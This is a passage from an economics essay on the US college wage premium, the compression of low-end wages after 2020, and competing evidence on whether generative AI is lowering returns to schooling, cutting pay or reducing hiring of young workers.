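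With the newer data, he also attributes about three-quarters of the turnaround in the premium after 1979 to slower growth in the supply of graduates, up from 62 per cent with data to 2017. The canonical model infers demand from the premium, so each extra year without a rise in the premium lowers the estimated growth of demand since 1979.

Several groups of economists have kept the supply-and-demand framework but disagree about why and when demand for graduates weakened.

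### Slower demand and easier substitution

Bengali and colleagues re-estimated the model on the March survey data for 1961–2023. Like Card and Lemieux, they treated graduates of different ages as imperfect substitutes. They also separated men from women, because women's share of graduate labour has risen from less than 40 per cent in the early 1960s to about half now. They fitted the standard equation, with a constant elasticity and a linear demand trend, separately to the years before and after 1997. The last column of the table shows what their estimates imply in a hypothetical case where the relative supply of graduates grows by 2 per cent a year.

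| Years | Supply coefficient | Implied elasticity | Demand trend (log points a year) | Change in premium (log points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–96 | −0.40 | 2.5 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| 1997–2023 | −0.17 | 6.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

If the 1961–96 equation had continued to hold, the premium in 2023 would have been about 25 log points higher. The main change is that the demand trend became only a quarter as steep. When employers can more easily replace college graduates with high-school graduates, each additional college graduate lowers the premium by less, but college graduates also gain less from being scarce.

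In their preferred version, Bengali and colleagues let both the trend and the elasticity change gradually. Demand pushes the premium up by a roughly constant amount each year until the mid-1980s, by less and less after that, and down from about 2010. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains why they do not attribute the end of the premium's rise to supply. Graduates rose from 31 per cent of the American labour force in 2000 to 45 per cent in January 2025, but their numbers were also growing in the 1980s, when the premium rose.

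The estimates for the later years are fragile. The supply coefficient of −0.17 has a standard error of 0.07, so the elasticity could be anywhere from about 3 to more than 30. When Bengali and colleagues drop the age and sex groups, supply and a straight-line trend together account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the premium after 1996, partly because the premium hardly moved. The preferred version implies, impossibly, that extra graduates raise graduates' relative pay by the end of the period. Bengali and colleagues put little weight on this result because the coefficient stays negative when they estimate it over a moving window of years.

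They also have some evidence that doesn't come from wages. According to McKay, in 2010 employers posted 1.2 online job advertisements that required a degree for every one that did not. By 2020 the figure was 0.6. This is consistent with weaker demand, but starting in 2010 exaggerates the fall, because unemployment was very high that year and high unemployment makes employers more likely to ask for degrees.

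### The end of a building boom

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, suggest why demand for skill might fall after a new technology has spread. They treat information technology as a general-purpose technology, one that changes most industries, as electricity did. Firms need people in cognitive jobs, such as managers, engineers and analysts, to install it and reorganise work around it. In the model, this work builds up a stock of "organisational capital", Ω, which wears out at a rate δ:

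change in Ω per year = Lᶜ − δ · Ω

A firm might need 100 units of organisational capital, each of which takes one person a year to build, and 5 per cent of the stock might wear out every year. Building the stock over five years takes more than 20 people, but maintaining it takes only five. Firms' demand for cognitive work therefore surges while they are building and drops when they finish, though it stays higher than before the technology arrived.

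Beaudry and colleagues mostly present evidence about jobs and investment. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in cognitive jobs grew until 2000 and then stalled, although the population kept getting better educated. The share of employed young graduates in cognitive jobs rose by 3.3 percentage points in the 1990s and fell by 3.1 in the 2000s. Investment in computers fell as a share of national output after 2000, and investment in software stopped growing. The sector that includes consultancies and computer-services firms, which help other firms install new systems, employed 17 per cent of young graduates in 1990, about 30 per cent in 2000 and about 24 per cent at the end of the 2000s.

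Cities where the share of people in managerial, professional and technical jobs grew more in the 1990s had larger falls in their overall employment rate in the 2000s. Across 231 urban areas, an extra percentage point of growth in that share went with an extra fall of about half a point in the employment rate.

Graduates who cannot find cognitive jobs take clerical and service jobs, pushing less educated people into worse jobs or out of work. Wages fall for both groups, so the ratio between them need not fall much. The theory is therefore a better explanation for a premium that levels off than for one that collapses.

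Some of this evidence has other explanations. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able to do a demanding job, and graduates would then move into less demanding jobs even if demand for skill had not changed. The data also stop in 2013. Beaudry and colleagues concede that the employment figures could instead reflect an unusually strong boom in 2000 between two deep recessions.

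### Technologies that become ordinary

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that graduates have an advantage because they learn to use new technologies sooner than other workers. As a technology ages, it becomes standard and the others catch up. The premium therefore depends on how many technologies are new at a given time.

Suppose that ten technologies arrive every decade, each lasts four decades, and all employ the same number of people. Graduates fill 60 per cent of the jobs in a technology's first decade and 20 per cent afterwards. The table shows what happens if the pace of arrival then permanently doubles.

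| Decade | New technologies | Older technologies | Graduates' share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 30 | 30% |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 36% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 31% |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 30% |

Demand for graduates jumps and then returns to its old level, even though technologies still arrive twice as fast as before. If only ten technologies arrived in the fifth decade, the graduate share would fall to 26 per cent.

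Hassan and colleagues used the text of patents and job advertisements to measure when new technologies arrived and which skills each one required. New technologies require many graduates at first and fewer as they age. The pace at which new technologies were created rose from the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. Given that history, their model generates a 32 per cent rise in the college premium, which begins to reverse in the 2010s.

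In Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), *New Technologies and the College Premium*, an earlier version of this work, the pace of technology creation accounted for only a quarter of the 105-log-point growth in total demand for graduates since 1980. The other three-quarters was a residual that the model does not explain, like Katz and Murphy's trend. The modelled rise in the premium matches the actual one only because this residual demand roughly offset the growing supply of graduates.

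The mechanism may also explain why the premium is higher in big cities, since new technologies reach them first. The typical technology in job advertisements was 34 years old in the most densely populated 1 per cent of places, compared with 52 years in the least dense half. If young graduates learn fastest, the premium should also rise first among the young, a pattern that Card and Lemieux attributed to supply.

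### A finding or a rescue?

Some critics think there is no puzzle to solve. The economist James Galbraith, writing for the Institute for New Economic Thinking after Katz's talk, suggested that the theory "wasn't valid to begin with". In the 1990s he and Thomas Ferguson had argued that macroeconomic and political events explain the American wage structure without reference to technology or skill. Galbraith also criticized the theory's mechanism, in which wages adjust until everyone has a job. But when the market for economists weakened in 2025, universities cut hiring rather than salaries, and Katz placed only three of his seven new PhD students in tenure-track jobs.

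One profession in one year is weak evidence against a theory about changes over decades, because pay can take years to adjust. Galbraith's alternative also does not easily explain why the premium flattened. Unions kept shrinking after 2000, and unemployment was high for years after the 2008 financial crisis. Both should have hurt workers without degrees most, but the premium rose much less than it had in the 1980s.

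His stronger objection is that nobody has seen a slowdown in technology. Digital devices spread extremely fast in these years, so economists who attribute the flat premium to a fall in skill bias may just be protecting the theory.

The slowdown in demand that Bengali and colleagues report is open to this criticism. They let the trend bend because the premium had flattened, and a curved trend with a changing elasticity could have fitted many other paths almost as well. Vogel's results also cast doubt on the slowdown, since adding the minimum wage to the equation removes most of it up to 2017.

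The explanations from Beaudry and colleagues and Hassan and colleagues are more convincing, because data on investment, occupations, patents or job advertisements could have contradicted them. However, they replace the original claim that the spread of computers raises graduates' relative pay with the claim that the effect comes from installing computers or learning to use them while they are new. The premium can therefore be flat even in a country where computers are widespread.

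Such a revision is legitimate if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Hassan and colleagues predict that the premium will go halfway back to its long-run level by 2080 if the pace of technology creation does not change again, though this will take a long time to test. Their theory also implies that another burst of new technology would raise the premium.

A bigger problem is that economists disagree about when growth in demand for graduates slowed. Autor, Katz and Kearney put the slowdown at 1992, Beaudry and colleagues put it around 2000, and Bengali and colleagues find a gradual one that began in the mid-1980s. If they were measuring a real event, their dates should be closer. The investment data are also inconclusive. Bowlus and colleagues found that spending on information technology began to recover around 2010. If this investment had driven the premium, the premium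 should have picked up again after that, but Katz has it rising only until 2015. A fall in demand for graduates after 2000 is plausible, but economists have not established it independently of the wages it is supposed to explain.

### Pay at the bottom after 2020

These theories explain little about the lowest-paid workers, whose pay rose faster than anyone else's after 2020. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) measured the change with hourly wages from the monthly survey. The 90/10 gap had widened by 28.6 log points between 1979 and 2019. By mid-2023 it had narrowed by 8.6 log points, reversing nearly a third of the rise in about three and a half years. An earlier version of the paper put the share at about a quarter. Almost three-quarters of the narrowing was between the 10th percentile and the median. Real pay at the 10th percentile rose by 7.8 per cent between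 January 2020 and June 2023, despite high inflation. The pay gap between white and Black workers, which had grown from 17 log points in 1980 to 26 in 2018, fell by 8 log points in five years.

Minimum wages explain little of the narrowing after 2020. Between 2015 and 2019, the 50/10 gap narrowed only in states whose minimum wage was above the federal one, but after 2020 it narrowed slightly more in the 21 states that used the federal minimum. A 10 per cent increase in a state's minimum wage was associated with a rise in pay at the 10th percentile of about 4 per cent in 2015–19 and about 1 per cent in 2020–23.

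Autor, Dube and McGrew attribute the narrowing to stronger competition among employers. Where employers have monopsony power, a shortage of cooks raises pay most at the worst-paying firms. Let ε be the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows if it raises pay by 1 per cent. For a less productive firm L and a more productive firm H, their model gives

w_L / w_H = (p_L / p_H)^(1/(ε+1))

where w is the wage and p is productivity. Suppose a café is half as productive as a hotel. If ε is 3, the café pays 84 per cent of the hotel's wage for the same worker. If workers start getting more job offers and ε rises to 5, it pays 89 per cent, and some of its staff leave for the hotel.

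Much of what happened fits this model:

- Young workers with no college education changed employers more often. The monthly rate rose from 3.2 per cent in 2017–19 to a peak of 4.0 per cent in 2021 and was back at its old level by 2023. The rate among graduates hardly changed.
- These young workers also moved more often from the lower-paying half of industries to the higher-paying half (1.00 per cent a month in 2021–23, up from 0.84), with no increase in moves the other way.
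- The gains that narrowed the wage distribution came from people changing jobs, not from raises for people who stayed.
- About 65 per cent of the fall in the variance of log wages between 2019 and 2023 was among workers of similar age and education. A lower price for a college degree cannot explain that part.

Comparisons of states support the same conclusion. Autor, Dube and McGrew measured labour-market tightness by combining the unemployment rate with the rate at which people move directly between jobs. In 2021–23, pay in the bottom quarter of the wage distribution grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in a state whose labour market was one standard deviation tighter than another's. For everyone else, the difference was about 2 points and not statistically significant.

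Direct evidence that employers lost power is weaker. The best sign would be that badly paid workers became even more likely to quit than better-paid ones. Among young workers with no college education, the elasticity of job changes with respect to pay went from −0.32 before the pandemic to −0.55 after it, but the difference is well within sampling error. The clearest increase in sensitivity to pay, among young workers in the lowest-paying industries, is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

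### Tight markets or unusual times?

Aboobaker and Skott (2025), in *The recent compression of US wage inequality*, accept that tight labour markets raise low pay, but they think special circumstances caused most of the narrowing. The 90/10 ratio barely responded to employment between 1993 and 2019, even during the 2008 recession, so past experience would have predicted a much smaller change. Tight labour markets also don't explain why the narrowing started when it did, because the ratio was already falling in the first half of 2021, when the labour market was still slacker than in 2019 on every standard measure.

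They put more weight on the disruption of the pandemic. Leisure and hospitality employed 11 per cent of American workers before it and accounted for about 30 per cent of the jobs lost in March and April 2020, when employment in the sector fell by 48 per cent. Employers seldom cut wages in a slump but have to raise them when all need to rehire at once, and in 2021 much of that rehiring was for low-paid jobs. The researchers also stress what they call "power-biased policy". Government payments let low-paid workers build up savings, which made it easier to turn down bad jobs.

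The timing is a good reason to doubt that labor market tightness is the whole explanation. The early narrowing is not just an effect of low-paid workers dropping out of the data, because Autor, Dube and McGrew find slightly more compression when they hold the mix of workers fixed. But Aboobaker and Skott do not estimate how much government payments or the upheaval contributed, which would be hard to do from a single episode in which so much changed at once. Autor, Dube and McGrew also mention the payments as a possible cause. In both accounts, pay at the bottom rose because workers were better able to leave or refuse bad jobs, and neither account relies on a change in technology.

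Wage gaps are only part of income inequality, which rose as they narrowed. According to Aboobaker and Skott, the top 1 per cent's share of American income rose from 18.2 per cent in 2020 to 20.7 per cent in 2023, while the bottom half's share fell from 13.7 to 13.4 per cent. Profits rose over the same period.

### Has the narrowing lasted?

Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* tracks hourly wages up to November 2025. Wages at the 10th percentile had kept most of their gain relative to the median and the 90th percentile, and the gain looks larger after adjusting for age, education and sex. However, real pay at the 10th percentile hardly grew in 2025, and Dube warns that the gains are vulnerable if unemployment rises. In the study that Marginal Revolution summarised, the college premium was still falling between 2022 and 2026.

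In data up to 2023, Bengali and colleagues find that the college premium instead rose slightly after the pandemic for both men and women. They suggest that the difference may arise because they divide annual earnings by weeks worked, while Autor, Dube and McGrew use hourly wages. Weekly pay also depends on hours. Suppose a high-school worker's rate rises from $20 to $22 an hour while her week shrinks from 42 to 39 hours, and a graduate still earns $35 an hour for 40 hours. The hourly premium falls from 75 to 59 per cent, but the weekly premium falls only from 67 to 63 per cent.

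The two studies also cover different people. Bengali and colleagues estimate the premium from full-time workers aged 25 to 64 whose highest qualification is a high-school diploma or a four-year degree. This excludes teenagers, part-timers and high-school dropouts, who are among the workers most likely to have gained from competition for low-paid workers. It also excludes people with master's degrees and doctorates, whose real wages fell the most among graduates between 2020 and 2023. Bengali and colleagues do not estimate how much each difference matters.

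Remote work may account for some of the fall in the hourly premium. According to Katz, about 40 per cent of college workers still work remotely, compared with less than 10 per cent of high-school workers. Surveys cited by Autor, Dube and McGrew suggest that workers value being able to work from home at about 8 per cent of their pay. If employers had offset that full value with lower wages, graduates' relative pay would have fallen by roughly 2 to 3 per cent, even without a fall in demand for graduates.

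## Does the same dispute arise over AI?

Economists are already having a similar argument about AI. Some find that AI is changing what employers pay for schooling and experience, and others find almost no effect on pay. Critics of the technology accounts reply that workers should worry more about employers' power than about AI. The dispute is harder to settle this time because AI fits neither of the older technology accounts well.

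### Why AI strains both technology accounts

In both technology accounts, computers mostly help graduates rather than replace them. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, learns from examples, so it can draft a contract or find a fault in a program even though nobody has written down how. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report that AI's score on a set of software-engineering problems rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of this is non-routine work that graduates do.

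The task model can easily account for AI if we assume that some of the automated tasks now belong to analysts instead of clerks. But the model then gives no firm prediction about who will lose, because that depends on whether AI replaces the expert tasks or the simple ones, as Autor and Thompson argued about earlier automation.

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, offer a more definite prediction. They divide what workers know into codified knowledge, which schools can teach from books, and judgement, which people acquire through practice. AI supplies codified knowledge. Let E be the worker's own codified knowledge, M the amount that AI adds and T the worker's judgement. A simple version of their model is

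output = √((E + M) · T)

Suppose T is 100 for everyone, and E is 150 for a graduate and 100 for a high-school worker. Without AI, the graduate produces 122 and the high-school worker 100, a gap of 22 per cent. If AI gives each of them another 100 units of codified knowledge, they produce 158 and 141, a gap of 12 per cent. AI makes both workers more productive but lowers the value of the graduate's schooling.

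Levy Yeyati and his co-authors also expect practice to be more valuable early in a career. If judgement and codified knowledge are hard to substitute for each other, judgement becomes the bottleneck once codified knowledge is easy to get, and people acquire judgement fastest in their first years at work. Later on, some of what people have learned loses its value because it belongs to old ways of working.

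In the theory of Hassan and colleagues, by contrast, any burst of new technology raises the college premium for a while.

### Has AI changed pay?

Brynjolfsson had earlier studied AI's effect on productivity with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in work published in 2025. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents gained far more than experienced ones. The researchers suggested that the assistant spread the best agents' methods to the rest.

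If pay followed productivity, AI would narrow wage gaps within this occupation. But a firm whose novices work faster may hire fewer of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of such evidence, points out that the firm could also keep its junior staff and take on more work, so the study does not show what happens to jobs.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked whether people who use chatbots earn more, as Krueger had asked about computers. In late 2024 they surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers, and matched the 25,000 replies to official records of earnings and hours. Compared with similar non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, users earned about 9 per cent more if their employers encouraged it and about 4 per cent more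 if they did not.

Both gaps already existed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings had changed since then, found no effect, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The premium for chatbots therefore reflected who used them, as the premium for pencils did in DiNardo and Pischke's study. Even people who used a chatbot daily, or who said it saved them more than an hour a day, had no measurable gain in earnings. Among users, 97.7 per cent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

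In Denmark, chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few people moved to affect average earnings.

This is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about the AI agents firms can use now. The method would also miss any change in pay that affected users and non-users alike. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 per cent share of all Danish earnings, which makes a large change of that kind unlikely.

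Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested their theory on American data and found an effect. They used the monthly survey from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as lawyers and software developers, with the quarter in the least exposed, such as truck drivers and waiters. Before ChatGPT, a year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, that return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the return in the least exposed occupations. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 for those 25 years in.

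These numbers imply that four years of college lost about 2.2 log points of value inside the exposed occupations. The national college premium fell by about 5 log points between 2022 and 2026 in the study that Marginal Revolution summarised, so this effect alone is too small to explain most of the fall.

The estimated fall in the return to schooling is also sensitive to how capped pay is treated. In April 2023 the Census Bureau changed how it records pay above its cap, which affects 11.5 per cent of observations in the exposed occupations but only 0.7 per cent in the others. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues treated the Bureau's substitute figures as actual pay, the fall shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. When they applied the old cap to every year, the fall was 0.53. The second check is better, because the substitute figures are the same for all capped workers in a month, which removes any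 differences in pay by schooling among them.

A comparison of two groups of occupations with low exposure was less reassuring. The return to schooling fell by a similar amount in the slightly more exposed group, but it had already been falling there before ChatGPT. E. Absawy used the same survey with an exposure score and found that the education premium had risen. The finding about experience is more robust, since it hardly changed under either treatment of the cap, though the evidence is weaker for older workers than for younger ones.

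### Fewer jobs for young workers

The clearest American evidence concerns hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15 per cent a year earlier.

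Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall, so there was no sign of mass job losses.

The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often. It was concentrated in occupations where people used the AI model Claude mainly to do whole tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it mainly for help with their work. Base pay hardly changed in either group, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

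A shortage of jobs for beginners may also explain part of the rise in the return to early experience. If firms become choosier, the young people they still hire into jobs exposed to AI will be more able on average, and their higher pay will be a composition effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### Unequal power or a new technology?

Critics of the technology accounts have extended their argument to AI. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, published in March 2024, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer repeat the Institute's view that policy decisions favouring employers slowed wage growth and that technology had little to do with it. They expect job growth elsewhere to replace any jobs AI destroys, as long as total spending in the economy holds up.

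Their "best 'AI policy'" is therefore better social insurance, fewer barriers to organising unions and low unemployment, with little about AI itself. The Economic Policy Institute repeated these recommendations in May 2026. It also argues that rules on how employers may use AI will disappoint if workers lack the power to bargain.

The absence of mass job losses so far fits this view. But the argument assumes that employers' power predates AI, and AI may add to that power. A worker's bargaining position depends on what other employers would offer, and if they all need fewer copywriters, a copywriter has less reason to refuse a small raise.

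*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) studies American industries that rely on office work, such as finance and professional services. It compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure to generative AI with those at the 10th. By 2025 the median hourly wage had fallen by 4.9 per cent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. In data from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job advertisements, advertised pay had fallen by 8.7 per cent and starting pay by 10.8 per cent by 2026 on the same comparison. Pay fell most for junior workers, whatever their age.

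The share of exposed workers who went straight from one employer to another each year also fell, by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while the share who dropped out of work for long did not rise. In the most exposed occupations, workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. Azar and colleagues take this as a sign that employers' monopsony power grew. Autor, Dube and McGrew thought the reverse had happened to low-paid workers after the pandemic.

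In the standard monopsony model, workers receive the fraction ε/(1 + ε) of what they produce, where ε again measures how strongly a firm's workforce responds to its pay. Economists usually take ε to be about twice the separation elasticity, which is the percentage by which the rate of leaving falls when pay rises by 1 per cent. Azar and colleagues put that elasticity at 2.27 on average, so ε is about 4.5 and workers receive about 82 per cent of what they produce. If AI lowered the separation elasticity to a hypothetical 1.8, workers would receive 78 per cent, and their pay would fall by about 4.5 per cent even though they produced as much as before.

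These wage results conflict with the payroll records, in which young workers' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. Revelio's figures for starting pay are partly estimates, based on advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and job characteristics. ADP records actual pay, but only base pay, and its clients tend to be larger firms. The government survey of employers also shows wages falling, so Revelio's estimates are not the only evidence of a decline. It is unclear whether AI has so far mainly affected pay or hiring.

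AI could also shift income from workers to the owners of the machines, as other automation does in the task model. Fortune (2026) quotes Bank of America analysts who say that higher profits relative to wages are widening the gap between rich and poor households. This is weak evidence about AI, because profits also rose between 2020 and 2023, when few firms used it.

If Azar and colleagues are right, the Institute's diagnosis is incomplete, but some of its remedies still make sense. A union or a wage floor can offset an employer's power to underpay, whether that power comes from weak labour law or from AI. It is less clear how much they can help if AI lowers the value of what workers produce.

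### Exposure, layoffs and interest rates

Most of these studies do not observe who uses AI, and instead rely on exposure scores, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do or assist with. One widely used index matches ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities, but does not specify whether AI helps or replaces the worker. Another estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures and finds marked differences between them, though the measures from 2021 onwards agree more.

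The choice of score can change the results. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues switched from the index of abilities to the index of tasks, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.42 log points, but most of the gain for early-career workers disappeared.

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Monroe's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that better-paid American workers are more exposed, though this depends on how AI is used. In India, *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) finds that graduates earn more in occupations exposed through high-skill abilities, whereas pay is lower in the most automatable clerical jobs. Anything that affects well-paid office work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

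The Danish survey shows only a loose link between exposure and use. In the 11 exposed occupations, only about 43 per cent of employers encouraged chatbots, and a worker's occupation explained only about a tenth of the variation in encouragement. Young workers' share of jobs fell in several of these occupations, as in America, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point fall. Either something else caused most of the decline or firms held back hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

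Companies' own explanations are no better a guide. A firm may blame AI for layoffs that were due to weak sales or earlier overhiring, and it can stop recruiting graduates because of AI without announcing it. The payroll records show fewer hires and no rise in departures, so a count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI could overstate its effect on people who have jobs and miss its effect on people looking for their first one.

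As with the personal computer, the timing complicates the explanation. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and remote work had spread since 2020. Either could have reduced hiring of young office workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested these explanations by adding measures of each to their comparison of occupations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth, between November 2022 and June 2026.

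| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0% |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. The education adjustment is hard to interpret. If AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, the adjustment is right and the larger estimate is misleading.

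Other researchers, using online CVs and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much more of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in their payroll data.

Part of the fall also began before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its old level by November 2022. It has since fallen by about 17 points more. A passing boom would explain the return to the old level but not the further fall, which continued after interest rates started to come down.

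The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2 percentage points in 2022–24, compared with 13 points in the payroll data over the same years. The survey gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

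### What would tell the accounts apart?

The most useful comparison would be between unionised and non-unionised workplaces that adopt the same AI for the same kind of work. If AI makes exposed workers' skills less valuable, a union contract may hold up their pay for a while, but it also gives the firm more reason to stop hiring or automate. If AI only helps employers pay workers less than the value of what they produce, a contract can prevent the pay cut without costing jobs, just as a minimum wage can under monopsony.

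| Outcome after a firm adopts AI | If AI lowers demand for exposed skills | If AI only strengthens employers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what exposed workers produce | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Pay without a union | Falls | Falls |
| Pay with a union | Holds up for a time | Holds up |
| Jobs with a union, relative to those without | Fall faster | Fall no faster |

Most existing data describe pay in non-union firms, which falls in both cases and so cannot be used to tell them apart. The number of jobs in unionised firms and direct measures of workers' output can be used to do so.

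Humlum and Vestergaard come closest to comparing the effects of chatbots under different kinds of pay-setting. In Denmark, collective agreements set teachers' pay centrally, while software developers and marketing staff negotiate much more individually. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or employment in any of these occupations. This suggests that rigid pay does not explain the null result, but it cannot show which kind of pay-setting protects workers better, because neither group saw a significant effect.

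An American version would be difficult. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90 per cent of American workers have no union representation, and the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* says the sectors most exposed to AI have the fewest union members. Union members are not guaranteed a say over AI either. In a survey described in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38 per cent of union members reported a contract clause on automated management or surveillance. The most common clauses only require employers to tell workers about such tools.

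Journalism may offer a small test. The NewsGuild, a union of news workers, told Axios that 85 to 90 of its contracts had explicit terms on AI. Researchers could compare pay and hiring at the newsrooms these contracts cover with pay and hiring at other newsrooms that use similar tools, although unions probably won such terms where they were already strong.

Limited data are another obstacle to settling the dispute. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that US government surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, without linking the answers to what happens to their workers. Newer surveys, such as the one Monroe (2026) describes in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, ask workers how they use it. To test the rival accounts, researchers would need to link such answers to payroll records, union coverage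 and each firm's profits, as Denmark already does for chatbot use and earnings. They would also need to follow unsuccessful job applicants, because the payroll records suggest that young workers are losing out before they are hired.
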